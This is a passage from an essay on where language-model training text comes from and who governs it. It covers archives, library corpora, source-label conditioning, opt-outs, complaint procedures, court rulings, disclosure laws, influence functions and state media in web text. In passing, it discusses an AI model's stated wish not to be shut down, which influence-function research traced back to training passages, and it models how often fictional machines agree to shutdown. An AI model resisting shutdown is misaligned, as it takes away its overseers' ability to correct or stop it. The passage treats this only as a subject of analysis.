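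Maemura draws three lessons from archives. First, every dataset is a partial and political selection, so researchers should study how it came to exist as well as what it contains. Second, dataset makers have obligations to people other than the rights holder. She cites Michelle Caswell and Marika Cifor, who argue that archivists have responsibilities to a record's creator, subjects and users, and to the wider community. For the housing file, a developer could learn from a licence field whether the city permits copying, but nothing about the family. Third, a completed form is only a guide for further interpretation. Maemura wants AI developers to train and employ "data archivists" to do that work, because a standard form is little use if nobody has time to fill it in properly.

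Even a partial record is better than none. Nobody could describe every document in a large corpus by hand, but a web address and a date take almost no effort to keep. With those two fields, an auditor can go back to the source, and a developer can find a site's pages when its owner asks for their removal. Even a licence field is useful, because it gives people something definite to check.

Archivists seldom describe every page. They describe a creator's records as a group, and this suits the web well because a few sites supply much of the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) found that the top 0.2 percent of sites in DCLM, a large web corpus, supplied about 42 percent of the text, and the top 2 percent supplied 65 percent. A small team could therefore cover a good part of a corpus by writing a careful paragraph about each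 of the biggest sites. The method would help least with small sites, where many minority communities probably publish, so the bare web address matters most there.

### A million library books

A corpus from a library can start with much better records. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of books from Harvard Library, which Google began scanning in 2006. Its 983,004 volumes, which the team believes are in the public domain, contain 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages.

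For each volume, the dataset has the text as the scanning software read it, a cleaned-up version where possible, and three kinds of description: bibliographic details from Harvard's catalogue, information about the source, and details the team generated with its own software. The team's experimental additions have a prefix in their field names, so users can tell librarians' entries from software estimates. The team also documents that it could not retrieve 70,922 of the 1,075,899 volumes on Google's list and does not fully know why.

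The catalogue also shows that about 60 percent of the volumes on the full list date from 1820 to 1920. Another 32 percent have no usable date, and that century accounts for 89 percent of the volumes that do. Many of the volumes' authors took empire for granted and assumed that women should not vote. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn users to expect racism, sexism and colonial attitudes, and they include a separate statement about harmful language in the catalogue descriptions.

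A model that learned mostly from these books would probably pick up some of those attitudes, although no one seems to have measured this. A developer could not tell which books to worry about from the date alone. An abolitionist pamphlet and a defence of slavery from 1855 have the same date and language, and a librarian might well have given them the same subject heading. Harris's term "sliver" also fits the collection, because Harvard's librarians chose what to acquire, Google scanned part of it, and the team released only what it believed to be out of copyright.

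### What a source label could teach a model

So far, provenance has been something for people to consult. It could also go into the training text, where the model itself would learn from it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simple equation for the effect:

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid c)\, P(w \mid c, s)$$

Here $w$ is the next token, $c$ is the text so far, and $s$ is the source, such as Wikipedia or Reddit. A model without source labels has to estimate the probability of each source from the text so far, $P(s \mid c)$, and use those probabilities as weights when averaging its predictions.

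In the earlier example, a computer facing shutdown agreed to it in 80 percent of source A's stories and 20 percent of source B's. A model that assigns a 30 percent chance to source A therefore predicts agreement with a probability of 38 percent. A few sentences in source A's style might raise the chance of source A to 90 percent, and the probability of agreement to 74 percent. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore push the model towards one source's habits without mentioning the source. If a label identifies the source, the probability of agreement becomes 80 percent for source A or 20 percent for source B.

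Labelling text with its origin could, in principle, help with old books. A model trained with "London, 1890" before a passage of contempt for colonised people could learn that such passages were common in that setting, instead of assigning them a slightly higher probability everywhere. The benefit may be small for Victorian prose, which is easy to recognise without a label. Labels should help more when the style reveals little about the source, as when a lobby group and a university both publish in plain modern English.

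Most of the experiments instead measured how quickly a model learns. Gao and colleagues at Princeton University placed the name of the website before each document for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the last 10 percent, so that the model would also work without these labels. On ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, their 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. When they kept the labels to the end of training and then tested the model without them, it averaged 50.3 percent, compared with 55.7 percent for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text.

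Replacing each site's name with a random string worked as well as using the real name. The benefit evidently came from marking which documents shared a source, whether or not the model could identify that source. This resembles the archivists' rule of keeping a creator's records together, though a random string is no use to an auditor.

The specificity of the label also matters. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, while broad labels for topic or quality did not speed up training. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tried more precise labels. A finer quality score also cut the number to 60 billion tokens, and open-ended descriptions of topic and format cut it to 80 billion. A field that only distinguishes "web" from "book" may therefore teach a model very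 little.

Labels don't always help, and can have a drawback. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that they improved performance on long prompts but not on short ones. A model that always has a label during training gets less practice at inferring the kind of text from a few words, which is often all that people send a chatbot. Developers have still adopted the method. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the developers of that released model put the content type, language, domain and source before each training example.

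There is little evidence on values. When Gao and colleagues gave their models the address of English Wikipedia and let them write freely, a classifier rated the results as less toxic than text the models wrote without an address. The effect was stronger in the model trained with labels, but the ordinary model showed it too. On the one test of their ten that measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, the labelled model scored 3.3 points higher than the ordinary one. Training the ordinary model for longer produced most of that gain. They trained each model once and did not study post-training.

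In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with or without labels at the top giving the web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with labels shifted towards the locally correct answer in 24.1 percent of paired questions, compared with 21.4 percent for the model trained without them. The prompt gave the country to both models, so this modest difference came from the training.

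They also ran existing tests of opinions, social norms and values in different countries. The labelled 3-billion-parameter model gained 8.4 points on opinions and 5.1 on norms, but its score on values did not change. These figures are harder to interpret because they compare a model that had labels in both training and prompt with one that had them in neither. Much of the gain may have come from naming the country in the prompt. After instruction training, the two gains shrank to 3.4 and 2.4 points, although in a 1-billion-parameter model they grew.

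Such tests mainly show whether a model can represent the views of people in a named place, not what the model itself prefers when nobody names one. Representing those views is a useful skill, but Mukherjee and colleagues warn that careless use of it could reinforce stereotypes. No experiment here trained models with and without source labels, gave both the same post-training and then compared their choices in dilemmas. The tag for unsafe text in *Safety Pretraining* did change how often a model complied with harmful requests, but it marked a passage's content rather than its source.

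Labels also cannot make up for missing text. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out all articles from one continent, the model became worse at predicting news from that continent, with or without labels. They recommend that developers keep the addresses and collect text from more places.

### When people withhold their text

Better records make it easier to ask permission, but some people refuse, which changes the balance of the remaining text. For example, a corpus might contain 1,000 documents about a mine planned on Indigenous land. Newspapers might then block crawlers from most of their articles, and the community might ask developers to remove most of its statements and recorded interviews.

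| Source | Documents before | Share, percent | Documents after | Share, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining company and its trade press | 500 | 50 | 500 | 77 |
| Newspapers | 300 | 30 | 100 | 15 |
| Indigenous community | 200 | 20 | 50 | 8 |

The company now supplies three-quarters of the text, even though it has not published any more than before. People who want to persuade the public have more reason to let crawlers in than people with something to sell or protect.

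A developer could triple the weight of the 50 remaining community documents to bring their share back to 20 percent. But the people who agreed to stay in may differ from those who left, for instance because they are the ones who support the mine. Filling the gap may also go against what the community wanted. Maemura cites Kieran Hegarty, who concludes from work on national web archives that an absence can result from a decision people made about their own records, and that archivists should not assume it needs repair.

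The national library of the Netherlands puts newspapers online that are still in copyright, under agreements with publishers that allow private use and research but not AI training. Steven Claeyssens, a curator there, said in an online discussion among librarians and archivists, *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests* (Padilla, 2026), that the developers of GPT-NL, a Dutch model with government backing, asked what they could use and received only public-domain material. The library has indications that large commercial companies crawled part of the copyrighted collection without asking, which would have given them more text, and newer text, than GPT-NL's developers received.

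Relying on the public domain skews any corpus toward older writing. Digital Scholarship mentions a petition to the US Copyright Office in which library and authors' groups warned that AI research limited to public-domain works would miss contemporary history, culture and society. This matters for a model's values because, as with the Harvard books, a developer who takes only text that nobody can object to gets a corpus with a lot of nineteenth-century writing and little about the social movements of the past hundred years.

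### Institutional control or open access

Archivists disagree about how much permission an AI developer should need. *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026), released in January, proposed a strict rule, "No access without control." Under this rule, an archive lets developers train a general-purpose model on its collections only if they can trace the model's output to particular items and credit them, and the archive keeps a contractual right to stop further use. Lo, who heads the university's library, does allow systems that look up a document to answer a user's question and cite it, because the archive can later remove the document.

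Lo's reason is that training is practically irreversible. The protocol's "Right to Stop" lets an archive that withdraws permission demand that a model be destroyed. Lo accepts that a company is unlikely to destroy a large commercial model built from many sources, and in that case the archive would settle for an end to new uses. The protocol generally doesn't cover public-domain material unless donors or communities have set conditions on it.

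Dave Hansen replied in *Library and Archives 101*, published by Authors Alliance, an American non-profit that supports authors who want their work to reach a wide public. He argues that libraries and archives do not usually make access depend on what a reader will do with the material. He admits that many hold some collections under donors' restrictions, but objects to ruling out a whole category of use. Current methods can only estimate how much a training document influenced an answer, so a rule that demands proper attribution amounts to a ban. Small research groups lack the lawyers that large companies have to negotiate the necessary contracts. An archive that hopes to sell access also has a motive to keep its collections offline for everybody.

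Hansen would still restrict particular records, for example where exposure could endanger living people. For other misuse, he relies on existing laws, such as those on fraud and defamation. He also points to the Wikimedia Foundation, which sells companies a structured feed of Wikipedia while keeping the encyclopedia free to read.

Lo (2026) answered the access argument in April in *Memory Without Origin*, rewording the rule as "no access without accountability". Lo writes that a researcher who reads an interview has consulted the collection, whereas a company that trains on it has permanently changed the archive's relationship with the people who gave it. Lo agrees that no one can yet trace a model's answers to its training documents, but takes this as a reason to refuse, arguing that an irreversible act calls for a higher standard.

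Lo seems right that training differs from lending, since a borrower can return a book. Hansen is right about the effect of the rule, and Lo more or less concedes it. Both could probably accept a more modest demand, that developers log which materials enter a training set, which Lo notes they can already do. A log would not satisfy the protocol, but it would let a developer leave a collection out of the next model and let outsiders see whose records the corpus contains.

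Institutions have mostly avoided fully taking one side. Twelve American university libraries were the founding signatories of the *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026), a voluntary commitment that presumes against broad commercial training on special collections. Each library still makes its own decisions, and the commitment lapses on 3 April 2027 unless the participants renew it, according to University of Virginia Library's *Frequently asked questions about the AI Statement of Shared Practice*. In *Research Library Collections and AI* (2026), the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) welcomed Lo's protocol as the start of an important conversation, but maintained that training on copyrighted works is fair use, meaning that American law allows it without permission. In October, ARL (2026) joined a court brief defending fair use in the *New York Times* case against OpenAI. Welcoming the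 protocol is compatible with defending fair use, because a law that permits training does not oblige an archive to hand over a donor's unpublished letters.

The Bodleian Libraries in Oxford have gone further in working with a developer. Minturn's *Protecting what remains* reports that OpenAI is to digitise public-domain dissertations from the fifteenth to nineteenth centuries there. Lo acknowledged that such work would take forever without the companies' money, but worries that archives will give up long-term control to get it.

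Oral histories and community records are the hardest cases when choosing text to shape a model's values. Jo and Gebru wanted datasets to include this material because it comes from people who write little online, but it is also what archivists have the strongest reasons to protect. In the same discussion, Ingrid Mason of the National Museum of Australia described a card catalogue with very sensitive information about First Nations people, which she expects no technology company will ever receive. Padilla, a university librarian in Nebraska, finds Hansen more persuasive than Lo overall but would keep exceptions for Indigenous data and oral histories. Those exceptions would protect the communities, but models would still learn about them mostly from what other people have written.

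## Complaints, appeals and public disclosure

People who object to how a language model describes them usually have nobody to appeal to about the training text that led to the description. Library readers, Wikipedia editors and newspaper readers can appeal to someone, though that person often has less power than they expect.

### A library complaint, from form to appeal

A reader who wants a public library to remove a book normally talks to a librarian first. Under the New Jersey State Library's *Model Request for Removal/Reconsideration of Library Material Form and Procedures* (2025), a reader who is still unhappy can speak to the director and then fill in a form. The book stays available during the review.

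One public library describes the later steps in *Guidelines and procedures for reconsideration of library materials*. A department head assesses the complaint, and the reader then has two weeks to appeal to the director. The director asks a committee of librarians to consider the book's reviews, the demand for it and its merit as a whole, rather than single passages. After the committee reports, the director makes a decision and writes to the reader within thirty days. The reader has another two weeks to appeal to the trustees. Library boards can generally keep a book, move it to another section or remove it.

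The American Library Association's *Statement of Policy* recommends that nobody remove a book before the full procedure ends, and that no employee be able to remove one alone. It also recommends giving people who want to keep a book a right to appeal, without which only people who want it removed get a hearing.

These safeguards don't work when officials skip them. The State Library of Oregon's *Oregon Intellectual Freedom Clearinghouse 2026 Report* (2026) counts 60 official challenges in the year to June 2026, but warns that administrators may settle some complaints by quietly removing books without a review. In those cases, people who don't know a book was removed can't appeal.

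Organised complaints can also take up too much of reviewers' time. In 2023, the *Washington Post* analysed more than 1,000 challenges to school library books and found that 11 people had filed 60 percent of them. If five committee members each spend eight hours reading each challenged book, 90 complaints from one person take 3,600 hours, nearly two years of full-time work. *Self-Audit*, a checklist for Wisconsin libraries, has a question on whether a library has set reasonable limits so that requests do not disrupt its normal work.

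The number of complaints matters even more where a complaint takes effect immediately. *The Court Case in Oregon That Could Have Book Censorship Repercussions* (Jensen, 2026) describes a Florida law on sexual content that requires schools to withdraw a challenged book within five days and keep it off the shelves until someone decides the case. Even a complainant with a weak case can therefore keep a book from readers for as long as the review lasts. Jensen campaigns against such removals, and a supporter would answer that a child might otherwise read the book during the review.

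### Wikipedia's committees and the press

A Wikipedia editor who objects to a sentence first raises it on the article's talk page, where editors discuss changes. If that fails, the editor can ask an uninvolved person for a third opinion, or open a request for comment, which invites the wider community to weigh in and usually runs for thirty days. An uninvolved editor then closes the discussion by weighing the arguments against Wikipedia's policies rather than counting votes. Editors can reopen the question later, and the site keeps every earlier version of the article.

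The last stage is the Arbitration Committee, a group of elected volunteers who can ban someone from a subject or from the whole site. They judge how editors behaved and generally refuse to decide what an article should say, so a person can win a case and still have the same complaint about the article.

Campaigners sometimes recruit people to influence a discussion. On articles about the Arab–Israeli conflict, the English Wikipedia limits editing to accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made at least 500 edits. This keeps out most recruits, but it also keeps out newcomers who have noticed a real mistake.

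Appeals within a community also fail when one faction controls it. For about a decade, a group of administrators on the Croatian Wikipedia favoured nationalist accounts of history and blocked editors who objected, and local appeals went to the same group. Conditions improved only after people from other Wikipedia projects intervened, and the Wikimedia Foundation published a critical assessment in 2021.

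Newspapers have tried both internal and external review. An ombudsman, also called a public editor, works for the newspaper, investigates readers' complaints and publishes the findings. *The New York Times* created the post in 2003, after its reporter Jayson Blair fabricated stories, and abolished it in 2017. Its public editors could embarrass the newsroom in print but had no power to order a correction.

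A press council is separate from any one newspaper. In Britain, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) can make a member publish a correction or an adverse ruling and decide where it appears. It can fine a publisher up to £1 million for serious and systemic failings, but it imposed no fines in its first decade. Membership is voluntary, and the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* never joined.

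IPSO received more than 25,000 complaints about a December 2022 column in the *Sun* by Jeremy Clarkson on the Duchess of Sussex. It investigated complaints from two women's organisations and ruled in 2023 that the column had discriminated against her because of her sex. IPSO required the newspaper to publish a summary of the ruling. This approach let IPSO acknowledge the mass complaint without basing its decision on the number of people who complained.

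IPSO's rule on discrimination protects individuals, not groups. In 2015, it rejected discrimination complaints about a column by Katie Hopkins that compared migrants to cockroaches, because the column did not name a particular person. A similar rule for training text would exclude many of the most likely complaints, since audits of filters mostly find harm to groups, such as speakers of a dialect.

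### Removing library books in court

In the United States, people who can't get a book back through a library or school board sometimes sue. The leading case began when three members of a New York school board attended a conservative group's conference, according to Quimbee's *Board of Education v. Pico*. The organisers handed out a list of objectionable books, and the members found ten of them in their schools' libraries. The board ordered several books removed, calling them "anti-American, anti-Christian, anti-Semitic, and just plain filthy". It then appointed a committee of parents and staff but rejected most of the committee's advice. Students sued after the board removed nine books.

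In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), students challenging a school board's removal of library books won the right to a trial, but no opinion on the constitutional question had a majority. Justice William Brennan's leading opinion gave school boards wide discretion over their libraries but made their motive for removing a book decisive. Officials could not remove books simply because they disliked the ideas in them, but they could remove a book for being vulgar throughout or unsuitable for pupils. Four justices would have let the board choose, and Justice Byron White voted for a trial without deciding what the Constitution required. The trial never took place because the board returned the books.

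The Fifth Circuit's *Little v. Llano County* (2025) concerned 17 books that a Texas county had removed from a public library. They included picture books about flatulence, a sex-education book and a history of the Ku Klux Klan. Residents had complained about some of the books, and the county's commissioners later dissolved the library board and put four of the complainants on a new one. Officials testified that staff had simply weeded the collection, using a standard test for books that are misleading, worn out, superseded, trivial, irrelevant or available elsewhere. The trial judge did not believe this and ordered the county to return all 17.

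A three-judge appeal panel reduced the number of books to eight in 2024. The two judges in the majority agreed that readers had a right to challenge removals but disagreed about the other nine books. The full court then reversed the decision by ten votes to seven. The majority held that the right to receive information does not let readers challenge a library's choices. It reasoned that readers can get a removed book elsewhere, and that a right to stop removals would logically become a right to demand purchases. It also cited the panel's disagreement as evidence that judges cannot apply such a right consistently.

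The judges also noted that the American Library Association had joined a brief describing weeding as neutral between viewpoints, even though a handbook it published advises librarians to discard items that reflect stereotypes or outdated thinking. Few people would want a library to keep every racist book it has bought, but if librarians may discard a book partly for its ideas, they need to justify doing so on grounds other than neutrality.

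Seven of the ten judges in the majority gave a second reason, that a library's choice of books is the government's own speech. The other three did not join that part of the opinion, though *Iowa Law Barring Books*, a 2026 post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, attributes the reason to the whole majority.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 December 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Little v. Llano County*. The ruling therefore stands in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, according to Publishers Weekly's *Supreme Court Denies Petition to Hear Little v. Llano County* (2025), but does not bind courts elsewhere.

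Other courts have reached different conclusions. In 2024 the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled that removing school library books is not government speech. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, welcomed the ruling. But in April 2026, judges on the same court upheld an Iowa law that bars books describing sex acts from school libraries. They treated a school library as part of the curriculum, which officials can control if they have reasonable educational grounds.

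In October 2026, the Eleventh Circuit ruled that members of a Florida school board must testify about why they removed particular books. According to Law360's *Florida Board Must Testify In Book Ban Suit, 11th Circ. Says*, legal privilege covers their adoption of a general policy, but not its application to individual titles. That distinction would help little with a pretraining corpus, where a page may be missing only because of its classifier score. It would be more useful to ask who chose the classifier and the threshold.

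### Whose speech a collection is

If a collection is the government's own speech, the First Amendment's free speech guarantee does not restrict what officials put in it. They can remove a book because they reject its politics, and residents who disagree have to persuade them or vote them out. If it isn't government speech, a court may be able to examine the officials' reasons. Supporters of the first view argue that every library has to choose which books to hold and that judges are poorly suited to making those choices. One objection is that elections do little to protect an unpopular minority's books.

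Neither view gives anyone a claim against a private AI developer. The First Amendment restricts the government, so a company can leave out a political movement's writing for purely partisan reasons without violating it. The amendment may also protect the company's choice. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which the Fifth Circuit relied on, the Supreme Court reasoned that compiling other people's speech can be expression. A developer could use the same argument against a law that dictated what its corpus contained.

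The argument may not fit a corpus well. The Fifth Circuit compared a library to a museum, whose curators recommend works by displaying them. A developer usually displays nothing, and may include a racist pamphlet so that the model can recognise racism, without recommending the pamphlet to anyone. However, the court also stressed that a library does not speak in the voices of its books. Because a model produces new text from its training documents, a court could reasonably treat its answers as closer to the company's speech than those documents are.

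### ROOTS and shared decisions

A developer can also involve outsiders before training, when their objections can still change the corpus. BigScience tried this in 2021 and 2022 with ROOTS, the multilingual dataset it built to train the BLOOM model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, coordinated the project. More than 1,000 researchers took part, most of them volunteers, and they split into groups working on areas such as finding sources, privacy and data governance.

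The participants who built ROOTS started with widely spoken languages, then let any three or more fluent speakers add another if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing. The collection ended up with 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. It includes Basque and Catalan but not German, Russian or Japanese, so the rule favored languages whose speakers were willing to do the work over languages with more speakers. Participants chose and documented the sources of about 62 percent of the text. The rest came from a web crawl, and fluent speakers helped set the filters for each language.

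Participation did not give languages equal shares of ROOTS. English makes up about 30 percent of it, and the African languages of the Niger-Congo family together make up well under 0.1 percent. Speakers can choose good sources, but they can't include text that nobody has digitised. Most of the volunteers were also researchers, who may have little in common with other speakers of their languages.

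The governance group proposed a lasting organisation in which the institutions that supplied text would keep control of it and could withdraw it. BigScience put little of this into practice, but it did adopt an ethical charter and build the search tool, where users can flag a passage and explain their objection.

BigScience received a grant, worth an estimated €3 million, of computing time on a French public supercomputer. Training BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, took about 1.1 million hours of computing on high-end chips. Nobody seems to have counted the volunteers' hours. If 1,000 people gave an average of two hours a week for a year, that would be about 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work. A large company could easily afford the computing and labor, but it would have to accept delays and let outsiders overrule its engineers.

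### What disclosure laws require

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training text. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. The European Commission published a template for this summary in July 2025. California's AB 2013 applies to developers who offer generative AI systems to the state's residents.

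| | EU public summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | January 2026, for systems released or substantially changed since 2022 |
| Sources | Names of large public datasets, general descriptions of licensed data, and the top 10 percent of crawled web domains by amount of content | A high-level summary of the datasets, including their sources or owners |
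| Amount of data | Broad ranges | Ranges or estimates |
| Processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Any cleaning or modification, and its intended purpose |
| Reasons for choosing text | No general requirement | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose |
| Penalty | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None specified in the law |

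Smaller companies can list fewer domains under the EU rules. The template also covers the purpose of each web crawler, but not why the developer kept some pages and discarded others. It is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data. A list of domains is quite useful to them because a newspaper, for example, can check whether its website is on it.

The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model, published an EU summary and much fuller technical documentation. OpenAI and Anthropic published statements for California that mostly describe broad categories of data, such as public web pages, licensed material and data from users. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

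If a developer names its datasets, a reader of either document can learn something about how the text was selected. Someone who sees FineWeb-Edu on the list can look up its educational classifier. But a list of domains doesn't show how much of their text the filters removed. A word list like C4's could remove a disproportionate share of African American Language from a new corpus without appearing in an EU summary.

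California's law comes closer to requiring reasons because developers must state a purpose, but they can probably comply by saying that filtering improves quality and safety. A useful answer would look more like this invented example: "We raised the quality threshold because doing so improved scores on science questions by two points. It also removed half of the recorded conversations, and we accepted that loss." Readers could dispute that decision, which they couldn't do if the developer mentioned only quality.

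### Tracing an answer to its documents

Most complaints about a model will start from an answer, because that is what users see. Data attribution tries to estimate which training documents made an answer more likely. The most direct method is to train the model again without a document and compare the results, which is far too expensive to repeat for every document. A common alternative estimates the difference from the finished model:

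$$I(z) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)$$

- $z$ is a training document, $q$ is the user's question and $a$ is the model's answer.
- $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)$ is the gradient for the document, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise its probability fastest. The other gradient is the same for the answer.
- $H$ describes how steeply the training loss curves in each direction. Dividing by it accounts for how strongly the rest of the corpus holds the parameters in place.

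A positive score means that giving the document slightly more weight would have made the answer more likely. Suppose a model has two parameters and $H$ is the identity matrix. If the answer's gradient is (1, 0) and a document's gradient is (0.5, 0.2), the score is 0.5. A second document with a gradient of (−0.3, 0.9) scores −0.3, so it made the answer slightly less likely.

Real models have billions of parameters, so researchers approximate $H$. Computing a gradient for every document takes roughly as much computation as training on the corpus again, so researchers usually search a sample. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). One answer they studied was a model's reply that it did not want to be shut down. The highest-scoring passages for the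 largest model involved survival and machines with human-like emotions, while those for a much smaller model mostly shared words with the answer. The influence was spread over many passages.

That spread makes it hard to base a complaint on one document. If 500 websites carry the same false story about a community, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, and its owner could truthfully say so. The complaint has to be about all 500 together. Scores for individual documents are a less reliable guide to their combined effect, because the formula describes small changes and removing a whole source is a large one.

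The most influential documents may also look irrelevant. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Google, 2024) found that the passages that most affected a model's factual answers often did not state the fact. A simple text search was better at finding passages that did. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training text for exact matches with an answer and returns them within seconds. A match proves that the words were in the corpus, but not that they caused the answer.

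Attribution is therefore better for choosing what to investigate than for proving a complaint. If most of the high-scoring passages come from one forum, the developer could train two small models, one with the forum and one without, and compare their answers. If each run needed as much computing as one of Tice and colleagues' models, the two would take about 40,000 hours, or $80,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A small difference between the models' answers could be due to chance, and the result might not hold in a larger model. Outsiders can't do any of this unless the developer gives them access to the model and its training text.

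### What an appeal could change

A developer who loses an appeal can correct a dataset quickly, much as a librarian can put a removed book back on the shelf, but the correction doesn't change models already trained on the data. Desai and colleagues report that Dolma's creators planned to keep updating their dataset as people asked them to remove personal information. Those updates would affect only models trained later.

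Even withdrawing a whole dataset may achieve little once other people have copies. Versions of BookCorpus, an early collection of books, remain available even though its creators no longer distribute it. The Pile was removed from its website because of a copyright complaint about one part of it, but developers continued to use the dataset.

Developers can satisfy a request to add text more easily than a request to remove it. To remove a source's influence reliably, a developer has to retrain from a point before the model was trained on that source, whereas missing text can be added in a late stage of training. For the models trained by Tice and colleagues, repeating midtraining would take about 1,800 hours, compared with 20,000 for a full run, if every token took the same compute. Late additions worked for their documents about AI behaviour, but nobody has shown that they work equally well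 for, say, a neglected dialect.

Suppose a speaker of African American Language complains that a model treats ordinary sentences in the dialect as mistakes. Reviewers could run a few hundred good texts in the dialect through the developer's filters and count how many pass. If the educational classifier rejects nearly all of them, the reviewers could order an exception for the next corpus and ask the developer to include the texts in the current model's next round of midtraining. They would not need attribution, because the complaint is about a rule that anyone with the classifier can test. They would need to know which filters the developer used, but neither disclosure law clearly requires the developer to say.

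Reviewers could collect such complaints and decide them together before the developer trains each new base model, since no developer will retrain for one complaint. They could group identical complaints and judge the reasons given, as IPSO did with the Clarkson column, so that a campaign with 25,000 signatures gets one careful answer. Jo and Gebru recommend recording what goes into a dataset and what staff remove, and having professional organisations review breaches of a common code of conduct. A later reviewer could use those records to check whether the developer carried out the reviewers' decisions.

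Complaints about privacy or safety may need a response before the next model is ready. In the meantime, a developer can train the current model to refuse certain questions, or block particular answers with separate software. Both can reduce immediate harm, but they leave the text in the corpus, and a developer might then consider the complaint resolved. Reviewers could prevent this by keeping the complaint open until the next corpus is ready.

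A body that rules on complaints about pretraining text would depend on the developer's willingness to obey it. *The New York Times* was able to abolish its public editor because the newspaper had created the post, and a company could likewise abolish its own review body after an expensive ruling. A contract or a law could make the body's decisions binding, but a law would give the government a say in which text a model learns from.

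## Control of the text by governments and owners

Even without a law on training data, a government can influence what a model learns by influencing what newspapers and websites publish. Crawlers then collect that text. The owner of the company training the model can change the corpus directly. Journalism researchers have studied influence by governments and owners since the 1950s.

### The editor, the wire and the owner

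David Manning White's *The "Gatekeeper"* (1964), a reprint of his 1950 study, follows one editor through a week in February 1949. The editor, whom White called Mr. Gates, chose the national and international news for a Midwestern newspaper with a circulation of about 30,000. Three news agencies sent him about 12,000 column inches of copy that week, and he printed a tenth of it. He kept the rejected stories and wrote on each one why he had turned it down.

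Some of his notes were openly partisan. He rejected one story with the words "He's too Red" and marked 16 others "Propaganda". He later admitted that he was prejudiced against the Catholic Church. White concluded that news selection is highly subjective.

White's own figures are less dramatic. Of the 1,333 reasons Mr. Gates wrote down for rejecting stories, 640 were a lack of space. Human interest stories and political news were the largest categories both in what the agencies sent and in what he printed. Whitney (1982) cites a study of 24 Iowa newspapers that each relied on a single Associated Press wire. The ranking of news types by their share of the wire and the ranking by their share of the newspapers agreed at 0.915, on a scale where 1 means identical. The editors could reject any story, but the agency had largely decided the mix of news they printed.

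Owners had influence too, usually without giving orders. *The Roots of a Sociology of News* (Reese and Ballinger, 2007) describes a 1955 study by Warren Breed, who had worked for a Hearst newspaper that sided with business in labour disputes. Breed interviewed 120 journalists and found that they learned a publisher's policy from what editors cut and from occasional reprimands. By the 1970s, according to *The Gate Keeper* (Dimmick, 1974), researchers were looking beyond editors' biases to the organisations they worked in.

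The engineer who sets a filter's threshold is in much the same position as Mr. Gates, the newspaper editor who chose which wire stories to print. The engineer chooses from the text that the crawl collected and follows the company's policy. The engineer's own politics probably affect the choice less than the crawl or the policy does.

### State media in ordinary web text

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripted articles to print. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether this text affects language models. Five of the paper's six studies are about China.

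For the first, they collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these with the Chinese pages in CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl. For each pair of documents, they calculated

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

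where $a$ and $b$ are lists of how often each five-word sequence occurs in the two documents. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Suppose an article contains 100 different sequences, and a web page with 2,500 different sequences includes the whole article. The score is 100 / (10 × 50) = 0.2, so the page counts as a match even though most of it is something else.

About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. A similar search for text from Chinese Wikipedia found only a twelfth as many. Among pages that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the leader or institution, while pages about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites. Many other sites have copied the text, so a developer who blocked the known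 sites would remove little of it.

Outsiders cannot search the training data of commercial models this way, so the second study looked for traces of state media in their output. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave models the first ten words and checked whether they produced the rest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

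In the third study, the researchers took Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on little Chinese, and gave it extra pretraining on one of three sets of text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or a random selection of other Chinese web pages. Every version then received the same post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time.

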